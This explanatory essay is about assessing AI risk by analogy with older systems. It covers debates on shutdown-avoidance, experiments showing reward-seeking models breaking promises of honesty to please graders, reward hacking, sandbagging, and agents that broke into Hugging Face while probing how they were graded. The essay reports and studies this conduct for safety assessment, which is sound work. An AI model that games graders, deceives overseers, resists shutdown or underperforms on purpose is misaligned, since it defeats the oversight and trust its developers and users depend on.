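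The 2021 proposal inferred from older AI systems that a provider's stated purpose shows where the risks lie. This was true of those systems because each was built for one job and could do only that job, but it does not hold for a general-purpose model. The older systems in the comparison were narrow AI products, not autocomplete, and nothing in the proposal suggests that language models have no aims or cannot plan.

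Much of the rest looks like ordinary lawmaking. Legislators have to write categories before they know what will fall into them, and companies and regulators already knew how product safety rules worked. How a model is used also still matters, because the same model can do more harm screening job applicants than writing poems. The lawmakers identified the gap within seven months and took until 2024 to fill it, which is slow compared with AI development but not unusual for a law that 27 countries have to negotiate. The Act still generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, an awkward holdover from product law given that the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test.

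### Low estimates that do not need the comparison

Some people estimate that catastrophic risk is low without making any claim about word prediction. The best-known example is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compares AI to electricity and the internet and describes it as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

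"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing a method, building products with it, individual decisions to adopt those products, and the products' wider spread through society. Each stage has its own delays. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

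In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the slow spread of AI supports only their economic forecast, though people often assume their whole case rests on it. On safety, they argue that people can control AI systems without first solving the problem of giving them the right goals. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. Organisations give a system more responsibility only after it has behaved well with less, and defences outside the model, such as network security, would limit the damage from one that misbehaved. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but treat it as an engineering problem.

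| Low estimate | What supports it | If the autocomplete comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fears of extinction are exaggerated (Edesess) | Chatbots only produce likely words | It loses its main support |
| Fears of mass job losses are speculative (Scherer) | Models are unreliable predictors, and productivity has not risen | The productivity figures remain |
| Economic change will take decades (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Earlier technologies spread slowly | Nothing changes |
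| Catastrophic misalignment is speculative (Narayanan and Kapoor) | People test systems before trusting them, and other defences limit the harm | Nothing changes, unless new abilities defeat the tests and defences |

Narayanan and Kapoor write that their view is not specific to language models and does not require progress to stall. They say that readers who found it more convincing after the disappointing release of GPT-5 may have misunderstood it, and that a breakthrough should not count against it either. Showing that language models can plan therefore does not address their argument.

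### Replies to the normal-technology view

An assessor can check Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparisons in the same way. Part of their evidence for slow adoption comes from about 50 uses of older statistical software, such as programs that predict crime or illness. One program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. It had done well in tests partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

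In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and colleagues reply that such software spread slowly because hospitals had to buy it, connect it to their computers and train staff, whereas a doctor can just open a chatbot. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. They argue that the boldest users, above all the AI companies themselves, will set the pace of adoption.

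This is a good objection to using the sepsis program as a guide, because a cause present in that case is missing in the new one. The 76% is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts doctors who asked for a second opinion and then made their own decision, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's claim was about handing consequential decisions to AI.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects more broadly that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". The adoption of electricity may show how long factories take to reorganise, but it can't show what happens when a technology also does the thinking.

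The same essay disputes calling catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. For Narayanan and Kapoor, a risk is speculative when nobody knows whether its true level is zero and research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast it with nuclear war, because more observation would tell us little about whether one will happen. They place catastrophic misalignment with the asteroid, while *AI is Not Normal Technology* places it nearer to nuclear war.

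The asteroid also seems a poor guide because it stayed the same, so astronomers could keep measuring it. AI developers release new models every few months, and a finding that one model is safe may not hold for the next. Calling a risk speculative is a good argument for more research, but it doesn't make the risk smaller while that research is done.

The Hugging Face break-in is a more direct test of this view. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but these agents did their damage during a developer's own test. Better isolation of the test environment, the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, might well have stopped them. The incident shows that a developer can fail to apply such controls, but it doesn't show whether they would hold against more capable agents.

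In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Stating this condition is useful because assessors then know what to watch for. Evidence that language models had begun to speed up their own development without limit would meet the condition, but better evidence that they are more than autocomplete would not.

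## Risk assessments that carry over the design of another kind of AI

Edesess and Scherer reached low risk estimates partly by treating language models as word predictors. Other people have judged the same models by comparing them with a far more dangerous AI, an imaginary one that takes whatever actions best achieve a fixed goal. Theorists studied this imaginary AI long before chatbots existed and found good reasons to fear it. Those reasons depend on how it chooses its actions, so they apply to a language model only if the model chooses in a similar way. The sixth step is to check alarming comparisons as strictly as reassuring ones. An assessor who skips this step may overestimate the risk or guard against the wrong danger.

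### The chess robot and its off switch

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would be dangerous without special precautions. It would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

Suppose the robot expects to win 100 games this year if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off before it plays any. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 90 wins. If it first disables the switch, which takes as long as winning one game, it can expect 99. A robot that always picks the option with the most expected wins will disable the switch, though it doesn't fear death or dislike its owner.

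The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He held that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant AI might care only about making paperclips. AIs with very different goals would still want many of the same means, such as survival, resources and protection from having their goals changed. A weak AI of this kind would have reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence that it was safe.

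Applied to language models, the argument goes:

1. Any very capable AI chooses its actions to achieve a long-term goal.
2. Almost any such goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no off switch.
3. Language models are becoming very capable.
4. So language models will seek resources and resist being switched off.

The first premise is the weak one. The chess robot and the paperclip maker can't support it, because their inventors stipulated that they maximise a goal. Omohundro did offer a reason to think that other systems would become like them: a system with inconsistent goals wastes resources, so it has an incentive to become more consistent. But this assumes that the system already tries to avoid waste and can redesign itself.

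### Nothing to gain by steering

A base model's initial training gives it no practice at steering events. The training text is fixed in advance. Whatever token the model predicts, the training program then shows it the actual next token, so a prediction can't make the rest of the text easier to predict. A base model in training has no move comparable to the chess robot's interference with its switch, which gains the robot nine wins.

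*Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher janus, instead compares a base model to a physics simulation, and the characters in its text to the things simulated. The laws of physics govern everything a chess player does, but they don't share the player's goal of winning. Similarly, a model that has learned to predict text can write a ruthless character or a kind one, depending on the prompt, without having either character's aims.

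This changes what an assessor should look for. Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love to a reporter and threatened some users. An assessor searching it for a single hidden goal could easily have missed the more practical problem that certain conversations brought out a hostile character. A model that simulates characters can still be dangerous, because a simulated criminal with access to a real computer can commit a real crime. The simulator comparison fits base models best, because post-training selects some characters over others, and reinforcement learning can reward a model for what its actions achieve.

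### What does reward do?

The word "reward" suggests that reinforcement learning produces something that wants rewards. The AI researcher Alex Turner disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the training program updates the network like this:

change in weights ∝ reward × (the direction that makes the actions just taken more likely)

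Reward only strengthens whatever went on inside the network before a success, and the network doesn't need a concept of reward for this to work. A robot that earns points for picking up litter might just learn to head for litter. Turner said that nobody should assume a network will come to value reward, but didn't rule it out.

A 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues shows that what an agent learns to pursue can differ from the reward used to train it. They trained an agent to play a video game in which the reward was a coin, always placed at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, which showed that it had learned neither to seek reward nor to do what its designers wanted.

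Yudkowsky had also compared AI training with evolution in a podcast. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, yet it produced people who use contraception. He inferred that training an AI towards a goal does not ensure that it will pursue that goal. Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, disputed the comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argued that evolution could select only genes, which set up the brain's learning process, and could not correct what each person then learned, whereas AI training directly adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour. In his view, this makes it more like a person's learning within a lifetime. Pope also thought that models trained on human writing would be much less alien than Yudkowsky feared.

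Pope seems right that evolution is a poor guide here, because it differs from AI training in a way that matters to the conclusion. But training directly adjusted the weights of the agent that ran past its coin, and the agent still learned the wrong thing. So Yudkowsky's conclusion can be true for some systems even though his comparison is weak.

### Were the arguments ever about today's models?

Defenders of Omohundro and Bostrom often say that objections like these concern the wrong kind of system. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a forum post from December 2023, argues that the classic arguments are about systems that can model the world and plot in it as people do, and that humans are the only known example. The post accepts that the language models of its day were not such systems, and that developers could make them 1,000 times larger without causing a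 catastrophe by accident. But it holds that the same lack of planning would stop them from making great scientific discoveries on their own. Developers are trying to overcome that limitation, and doing so would also remove what had kept the models safe.

The post describes how this could happen unnoticed. A researcher correctly concludes that language models are safe, later makes a small change to overcome a weakness, and still believes the conclusion after the change has made it false. That would be a good reason for rules requiring a new assessment when a design changes.

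Something like this may already have happened. The post's assurance about safety applied only while developers kept using the training methods of 2023, and they have since added much more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Claude's help with the Riemann hypothesis suggests that the limit on discovery has at least weakened. If so, by the post's reasoning, the assurance should have weakened too.

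This defence can become impossible to test. If a highly capable system turns out not to plot, a defender can say that it wasn't the kind of system the arguments were about. One commenter described a possibility that the post had neglected, in which models become able to automate research while still doing all their serious planning in a written chain of thought that people could read. The commenter gave this a chance of about 15%. Another commenter thought it much more likely, partly because of Merrill and Sabharwal's proof of limits on what a transformer can do in one pass.

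An assessor can avoid the problem by making the argument conditional. If a system picks actions for their long-term effects and persists when something blocks it, then the argument that it has reason to avoid being switched off applies to it. Experiments can then test whether a particular model behaves this way.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The best recent experiment on this question tests whether a model acts on its beliefs about its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its work in training. A model that does so is *reward-seeking*, which is narrower than having a long-term goal. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves just like a model that cares about the developer's wishes, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

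In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They started with saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, none of which had safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other's, the preferences were reversed. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

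An earlier version of the method, which taught a model only one party's preference, had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership wanted it too, and adopted it. Giving the two parties opposite preferences removed this ambiguity. The researchers also tried the improved method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time.

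In the most striking test, a model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Early in training, changing the model's belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise. Late in training, the same change multiplied the odds by about 68, raising the rate of broken promises from 9% to 87%. The late model could be honest, as the 9% rate shows, but its honesty apparently depended on what it thought would score well.

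The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests, where the preferences concerned trivial matters such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, the leadership and an invented European law. When the documents described conflicts between those other parties, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training. Training had therefore made the models more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just more responsive to any document they read.

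These results come from one training run of a model that is now several generations old, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different from o3's, or o3 may be unusual. Whatever the reason, an assessor can't infer that a model seeks reward just because its developer used reinforcement learning.

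### Seeking reward without cheating

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of each occurring without the other.

| | Doesn't reason about what earns reward | Reasons about what earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as intended | Solves a coding task normally | Could cheat on the tests but expects the grader to notice, so doesn't |
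| Cheats | A game-playing boat circles forever to collect points | Cheats on the tests because it expects a higher score |

The boat belongs with Turner's litter-collecting robot, since it had no concept of a grader. The top right case is the most awkward for an assessor, because the model passes the test for a reason that may not hold once it believes nobody is grading it. Bostrom's warning about good behaviour in tests therefore applies to this model even if it has no long-term plan.

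The two tendencies may still reinforce each other. Højmark and colleagues found that the behaviour of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader by 33 percentage points on average. In a version trained to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can spread a habit that nobody chose to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. In its usual form, it is

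change in a trait's average = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is how much of the trait an individual has, *w* is that individual's success and *w̄* is the average success. The first term measures selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to be more successful. The second covers changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next.

For a language model, the individuals are its attempts at a task. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 10% of its attempts, and that those attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If training strengthens attempts in proportion to their success and the second term is zero, such thoughts will appear in 0.06/0.51, or 11.8%, of attempts in the next round. Their odds grow by a fifth each round, so after about a dozen rounds they would appear in half of all attempts. This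 can happen without training favoring thoughts about the grader directly, as long as those thoughts are correlated with success.

The paper tested the equation on a model learning to solve school mathematics problems, using patterns of activity partway through the network as the traits. The researchers froze the network up to that point, so the traits could become more or less common only if the model wrote different answers. The equation described the changes accurately. A pattern's correlation with reward at the start of training helped predict whether the pattern would spread, but was a poor predictor of how far.

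Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Training diversity may be one of those pressures. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

As an invented example, suppose a narrow trick starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking, and each round of training multiplies the weight of any strategy that works by 1.2. After 40 rounds in a single environment, the trick is still 1,000 times as common because both have grown equally. If the 40 rounds are instead spread evenly over 20 environments, each with its own trick, each trick gets two rounds and grows by a factor of 1.44. Reward-seeking works in all of them, so it grows by a factor of about 1,470 and ends up about as common as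 each trick.

*Physics of RL* develops the hypothesis in its own simplified mathematical model. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for reward-seeking to prevail. The threshold is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

However, sincerely trying to do what the user wants also works in many environments, so variety should help that strategy too. It earns the same score as reward-seeking wherever the grader rewards the right thing. Reward-seeking scores higher where graders make mistakes that a model can anticipate. The obvious test would be to compare two training runs with equally good graders and equal computing but different task variety.

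Developers can also aim reinforcement learning at better traits. OpenAI found that training models to be truthful and open to correction in realistic scenarios improved their results on several other alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on other models. Whether reinforcement learning improves or worsens alignment seems to depend on what developers reward and how well they can check it.

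### How much of the goal-maximiser is left?

These studies bring back some of the picture that Simulators and Turner's essay had called into question.

| Claim about language models | Evidence |
|---|---|
| They can act on what they believe will earn reward | Found in o3, not found in Olmo 3 |
| They can do so against their developer's wishes | Found in o3 when honesty and reward conflicted |
| They pursue one goal in every situation | Not shown. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to vary with the situation |
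| They want reward as a means to some further end | Not shown. The measure can't separate this from wanting reward for its own sake |
| They seek resources or resist shutdown to protect a goal | Not tested in these studies |

An assessor therefore has good reason to test whether a model behaves differently when it thinks a grader is absent or easy to fool. The danger extends beyond broken promises in a test, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them. But these studies don't show that a model is secretly planning to take over, because that claim depends on the last three rows, for which they provide no evidence.

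### When the language model is the older system

Language models are now familiar enough to cause the same error. In two essays from 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that his colleagues judge all future AI by language models. He guessed, without survey data, that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see these models as on a smooth path to *superintelligence*, AI that is much better and faster than humans at figuring things out in essentially every field. He wrote that these people agree, when asked directly, that the design of AI might change first, but answer any other question about the future as if it won't.

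Byrnes expects a design that works more like the human brain to overtake language models. It would learn mainly by reinforcement and plan with its own model of the world. Byrnes thinks it would have less in common with a chatbot than with MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself to play board and video games.

The second essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, explains why Byrnes expects this design to have worse motives. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating text. When people in the text are kind, the model learns to produce kind behaviour, usually without any ruthless plan behind it. A brain-like system that watched the same people would learn only facts about them. If it saw Ahmed queue for an ice cream and get one, it would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but it would want to join the queue only if it already wanted ice cream. By default, it would treat people like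 any other mechanism it could exploit.

Humans learn in a similar way and are mostly not ruthless, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. Nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would give an AI equivalent drives. A badly written one could lead a system to do literally what its code rewards, an old problem that people paid less attention to because of chatbots. For example, a program that played Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing.

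Byrnes uses a partly made-up example about a hard mathematical proof to show how much language models owe to imitation. An untrained network might produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Its first training, which is by imitation, raises this to 0.1%, and later stages raise it to 30%. On a logarithmic scale, the first training accounts for about 95% of the improvement, less than the 99% that Byrnes suggests for current models in general. The remaining few per cent could still determine whether a model cheats, so the share of ability that comes from imitation doesn't directly measure safety. Byrnes accepts something close to this, since he thinks that reinforcement learning is already making language models less trustworthy and that people should worry more as developers use more of it.

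Byrnes identifies the cause of a reassuring feature in the older system and argues that the new one will lack it. This is a good reason not to infer that a brain-like AI will be nice because Claude seems nice. His claim that it will be ruthless needs separate support, because an AI that lacks one source of kindness could still have another. He supports the claim with the reasoning about Ahmed, which is plausible but hasn't been tested on any brain-like AI.

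### How fast would a new design improve?

Byrnes also expects the new design to improve extremely quickly. He thinks that once it does anything impressive that existing AI can't, turning it into superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, puts the comparable work at millions of person-years. His main reason for the low estimate is that intelligence may have a fairly simple core, so most of the work would come before the system looked useful.

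Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that developers would have a weaker, less efficient version of the design before they had the complete one, and could combine it with language models or train it partly by imitation. The new method would then continue existing trends. Greenblatt also pointed out that modern language models took years to develop even though they too have a simple core, which can be explained in about 30 pages.

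Byrnes and Greenblatt disagreed about what game-playing programs show. Byrnes used AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess from scratch, as an example of a system that needs little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman. Greenblatt estimated that this step took 30 to 300 times as much computing, based on gains of 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase. For AI in general, he expected a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top experts. At that rate, the same step, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations, would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing.

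Byrnes answered that mixing in imitation might hold the new design back. If Alice repeated whatever she heard Bob say, she would probably learn less than if she stopped to ask whether Bob was right. Byrnes therefore expects a mixed system to be no better than a language model. In his version of the Go comparison, language models are like the older, decent Go programs, and the new design is like the one that overtook them. Greenblatt remarked that, if so, language models would first automate a large part of human work, which is quite different from a superintelligence emerging from somebody's basement.

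Greenblatt's point about mixing seems stronger to me than a general appeal to smooth progress, because developers have an obvious commercial reason to try mixing.

 Whether mixing would work is an open technical question, and neither of them had a system to test it on.

Greenblatt also denied that his forecast depends on language models reaching superintelligence. He has no strong view on whether they will, and he expects the transition to take about six months to a few years, possibly a decade, even if a different design replaces them. So evidence that language models have a limit would do little to refute him, just as evidence that they can plan does little to refute Narayanan and Kapoor.

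### Would a new design buy time?

Some people draw comfort from the idea that language models will never be enough, since the danger must then be far off. Scott Alexander rejects this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). His estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already. In its usual mathematical form, if *T* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting at least another *t* years for the next is

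*T*/(*T* + *t*)

The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so there is a 50% chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Modern deep learning began about 16 years before, which gives a 25% chance of an advance of that size within just over five years.

The rule uses no information about AI, and it estimates the wait for any one advance of a certain size. If human-level AI needs two or three such advances, or one of a particular kind, the wait could be much longer. But Alexander is arguing only that "it will take a new paradigm" is no reason to expect decades of safety, and the estimate is good enough for that.

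Alexander also argues that a new design would hardly disturb the trend. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT building larger systems, and the large computers now exist. If language models stopped improving, he argues, companies would spend a few months trying out alternatives and then carry on from where they had left off. Some researchers are already trying alternatives. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes people who suspect that either the architecture of language models or the way they learn will keep them from matching human minds.

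This argument is about timing and doesn't address Byrnes's worry about motives. If both are right, the situation is worse than either describes alone, because a design with unfamiliar motives would arrive soon, with enormous computers already available to run it. Safety tests developed for language models might not work on it, and there would be little time to develop others.

### What each of them should expect to see

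| | Byrnes | Greenblatt | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early versions of a new design | Unimpressive until the work is nearly done | Useful, and probably mixed with language models | Ideas that companies already have on hand when scaling stalls |
| Progress after that | At most about 30 person-years of research to superintelligence | Months to years, with heavy use of computing | About the same rate as before |
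| Effect of adding imitation | No better than a language model | Useful results earlier | No prediction |

Calendar dates alone may not settle the dispute, because a team of 60 could do 30 person-years of research in six months, which is also the short end of Greenblatt's range. An observer would learn more from how much research and computing the last stage needed, and from whether weaker versions had been useful.

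The starting point for Byrnes's prediction also moves, because he counts from when a new design does impressive things that language models can't. As language models improve, a new design has to be more capable to reach that point, which leaves a smaller gap between it and superintelligence. A short final stage would be much stronger evidence for Byrnes if it began from the abilities that language models had in 2025 than if it began after they had matched human experts at most work.

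## A procedure for assessing an unfamiliar system

Byrnes, Greenblatt and Alexander argued about systems nobody has built. Someone deciding whether to release or buy an existing system can examine and test it, combining the checks described so far into one procedure.

| Stage | Who does it | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system as people will use it | The engineers who will run it | A list of its parts, tools, memory, logins and settings |
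| Name at least two older systems it resembles | Several experts, writing separately | Older systems, with what happened in each case |
| Limit what each comparison may carry over | A risk analyst | One sentence for each inferred claim, with its cause |
| Test the system directly | Testers, some from outside | Results, with the conditions of each test |
| Write dated predictions | The risk analyst, before the system goes into use | A list that anyone can score |
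| Set the changes that force a new assessment | The analyst proposes them and the board approves | A list of triggers, with a person watching each |

The analyst should not be someone who wants the system to go ahead. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's technology directorate, describes a similar division for AI developers, with separate roles for owning a risk, monitoring it, overseeing the process and giving assurance that the process is adequate. A head of product can own a risk, for example, but another executive has to monitor it. A small buyer could manage with two people, as long as one of them gains nothing from the purchase.

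To see how the stages fit together, suppose a water company wants to buy Tern, an AI agent that repairs faults in pumping-station software. The company worries most that Tern might be able to get from the fault-reporting network into the pump controls, which nobody has given it access to.

### What exactly will run?

Tern's brochure calls it "an assistant built on a language model", which was also true of the assistant the company bought from the same developer last year. Lin recommends always specifying the software around a model, its tools and how the product picks tokens. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also asks developers to consider how much computing power a model will have when people use it.

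The engineers' description shows what the brochure leaves out.

| | Last year's assistant | Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer | Transformer |
| Post-training | Answering technicians' questions, writing short scripts | The same, plus reinforcement learning on repairs |
| Longest run | 10 minutes | 8 hours |
| Memory | The current job | Notes that it keeps between jobs |
| Logins | Fault-reporting network | Fault-reporting network |
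| Human check | A technician approves every script | A technician reviews the finished repair |

If the developer sells some customers a version with fewer safeguards, that version needs its own column. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have mostly evaluated the standard public version of a model. They have less consistently considered other arrangements that could change the risk, such as special access for trusted users.

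### Why one comparison is not enough

People looking for a precedent often stop at the first one that supports what they already expect. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on the British port of Milford Haven, which they considered the most comparable site. Two critics pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

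Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a remedy in which an administrator describes a situation to several experts. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible before considering how similar they are. The expert then writes down similarities and differences, rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new situation. The administrator takes the outcome of the expert's highest-rated case as the forecast, so the expert can't override the evidence.

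Green and Armstrong tried this on eight real conflicts, including a pay dispute and a hostile takeover, and disguised them where necessary. A draft of their paper, *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), gives the percentage of correct forecasts for each conflict.

| Conflict | Guessing at random | Experts' unaided judgment | Structured comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 0 | 8 |
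| Artists' sit-in | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Athletes' pay | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Factory investment | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Supermarket deal | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Dispute over a dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

The average gain of 14 points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.04 in a one-sided test), but about three quarters of it comes from the athletes and dam cases, and the method did worse than unaided judgment on the nurses case. Green and Armstrong also didn't assign experts to the two methods at random. The structured questionnaire took more work and drew fewer replies, so the people who completed it may have been more committed.

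Experts who could think of at least two similar cases, and who had direct experience of the closest one, were right 60% of the time. This is the best support for naming two older systems. However, it may only show that people who know more cases forecast better. If so, requiring an inexperienced analyst to find a second case would help less. Discussing the problem with other people did not improve accuracy, so experts can write their lists separately with little loss of accuracy.

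The study was about human decisions, and the experts chose from lists of three to six possible outcomes. Someone assessing an AI system seldom has such a list. Even the structured forecasts were wrong more often than right, so they are better used to decide what to test than to replace testing.

### Limiting the comparison and arguing against it

The water company's experts name two older systems. One is last year's assistant, which never reached the pump controls when testers let it try. The other is coding agents in general, which work for hours, look for ways around obstacles, and include the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

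The analyst now looks for the cause of last year's failure, much as one would when filling in Hesse's table. The pump controllers use an obscure command language that the assistant couldn't work out, and the developer says it has added no training on that language. The analyst therefore writes: "Tern will probably fail to control the pumps because it does not know the controllers' language." The analyst may carry over nothing else from the comparison. One sentence of this kind seemed to help in Moreau's second experiment on the digital camera.

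Then the analyst argues against the sentence. *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this habit. Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read two studies with opposite results on whether it deters murder. They tended to find the study that agreed with them more convincing. Asking them to be objective and unbiased didn't help. The bias disappeared when the researchers asked them to consider whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite.

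A similar method has worked on experts. Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues (2000) asked German car mechanics and dealers to value a used car after mentioning a high or low price. The price influenced the experts' valuations, but much less when the researchers first asked them for arguments against it. An older system may influence an analyst in the same way, though neither experiment involved AI or a judgment that took weeks.

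For Tern, the analyst finds three arguments against the sentence. Tern has eight hours instead of ten minutes, it can keep notes, and it can read the controllers' manuals on the network, so it might learn the language on the job. The analyst still thinks the comparison with last year's assistant is 90% likely to hold.

### From 0.1% to 2.1%

If the comparison holds, the analyst puts the chance that Tern can take over the pumps at 0.1%. If it fails, Tern is more like the coding agents, and the analyst puts the chance at 20%. The overall estimate is

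0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%

This is about 21 times what the analyst would have reported by assuming the comparison holds. More than 95% of the estimate comes from the possibility that the comparison fails. Further work on the 0.1% is almost pointless, since halving it would only lower the estimate to 2.05%. Raising trust in the comparison from 90% to 95% would nearly halve the estimate.

Whether to pay for more testing depends on what the company would do with the result. Suppose that isolating the pump controls from the rest of the network costs €300,000 and removes the danger. If Tern has the ability and the company doesn't isolate the controls, the expected damage is €10 million. Isolation is worth its price only if the estimated chance that Tern has the ability is above 3%, which corresponds to trust in the comparison below about 85%. At 90% trust, the expected damage is €209,000,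 so without a test the company would save money by leaving the controls as they are.

Suppose a test detects the ability 80% of the time when Tern has it and never gives a false alarm. Each detection saves €9.7 million, the damage minus the cost of isolation. At 90% trust, the test is worth 2.09% × 0.8 × €9.7 million, or about €162,000.

| Trust in the comparison | Estimate | Cheaper choice without a test | What the test is worth |
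|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.1% | Isolate | €75,000 |
| 80% | 4.1% | Isolate | €209,000 |
| 90% | 2.1% | Don't isolate | €162,000 |
| 95% | 1.1% | Don't isolate | €85,000 |
| 99% | 0.3% | Don't isolate | €23,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | Don't isolate | €9,000 |

If the test costs €50,000, the company should run it when trust is between about 44% and 97%. Above that range, the test is unlikely to find anything. Below it, the company should isolate the controls without testing, because the risk would remain so high even after a clean result that skipping isolation would save too little, if anything, to pay for the test. The test is worth most near the 3% threshold, where the decision is hardest, rather than where the danger is greatest.

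These numbers are invented, and the 20% is the least reliable because it comes from a loose comparison. Precautions can require substantial resources in practice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

### Tests built for last year's system

*Elicitation* is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test, through prompts, tools, time and further training. With too little of it, the result reflects the limits of the test instead of the model's ability. The company's test from last year, for instance, stops after ten minutes. That was long enough for the old assistant, but Tern would not have finished reading the manuals by then.

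Old tests can also underestimate a new system in other ways. A set of written questions gives an agent no chance to try something, see it fail and correct it. Scoring software may treat a request to use a tool as a garbled answer. A model may refuse a task it could do, or recognise a test and deliberately do badly (*sandbagging*).

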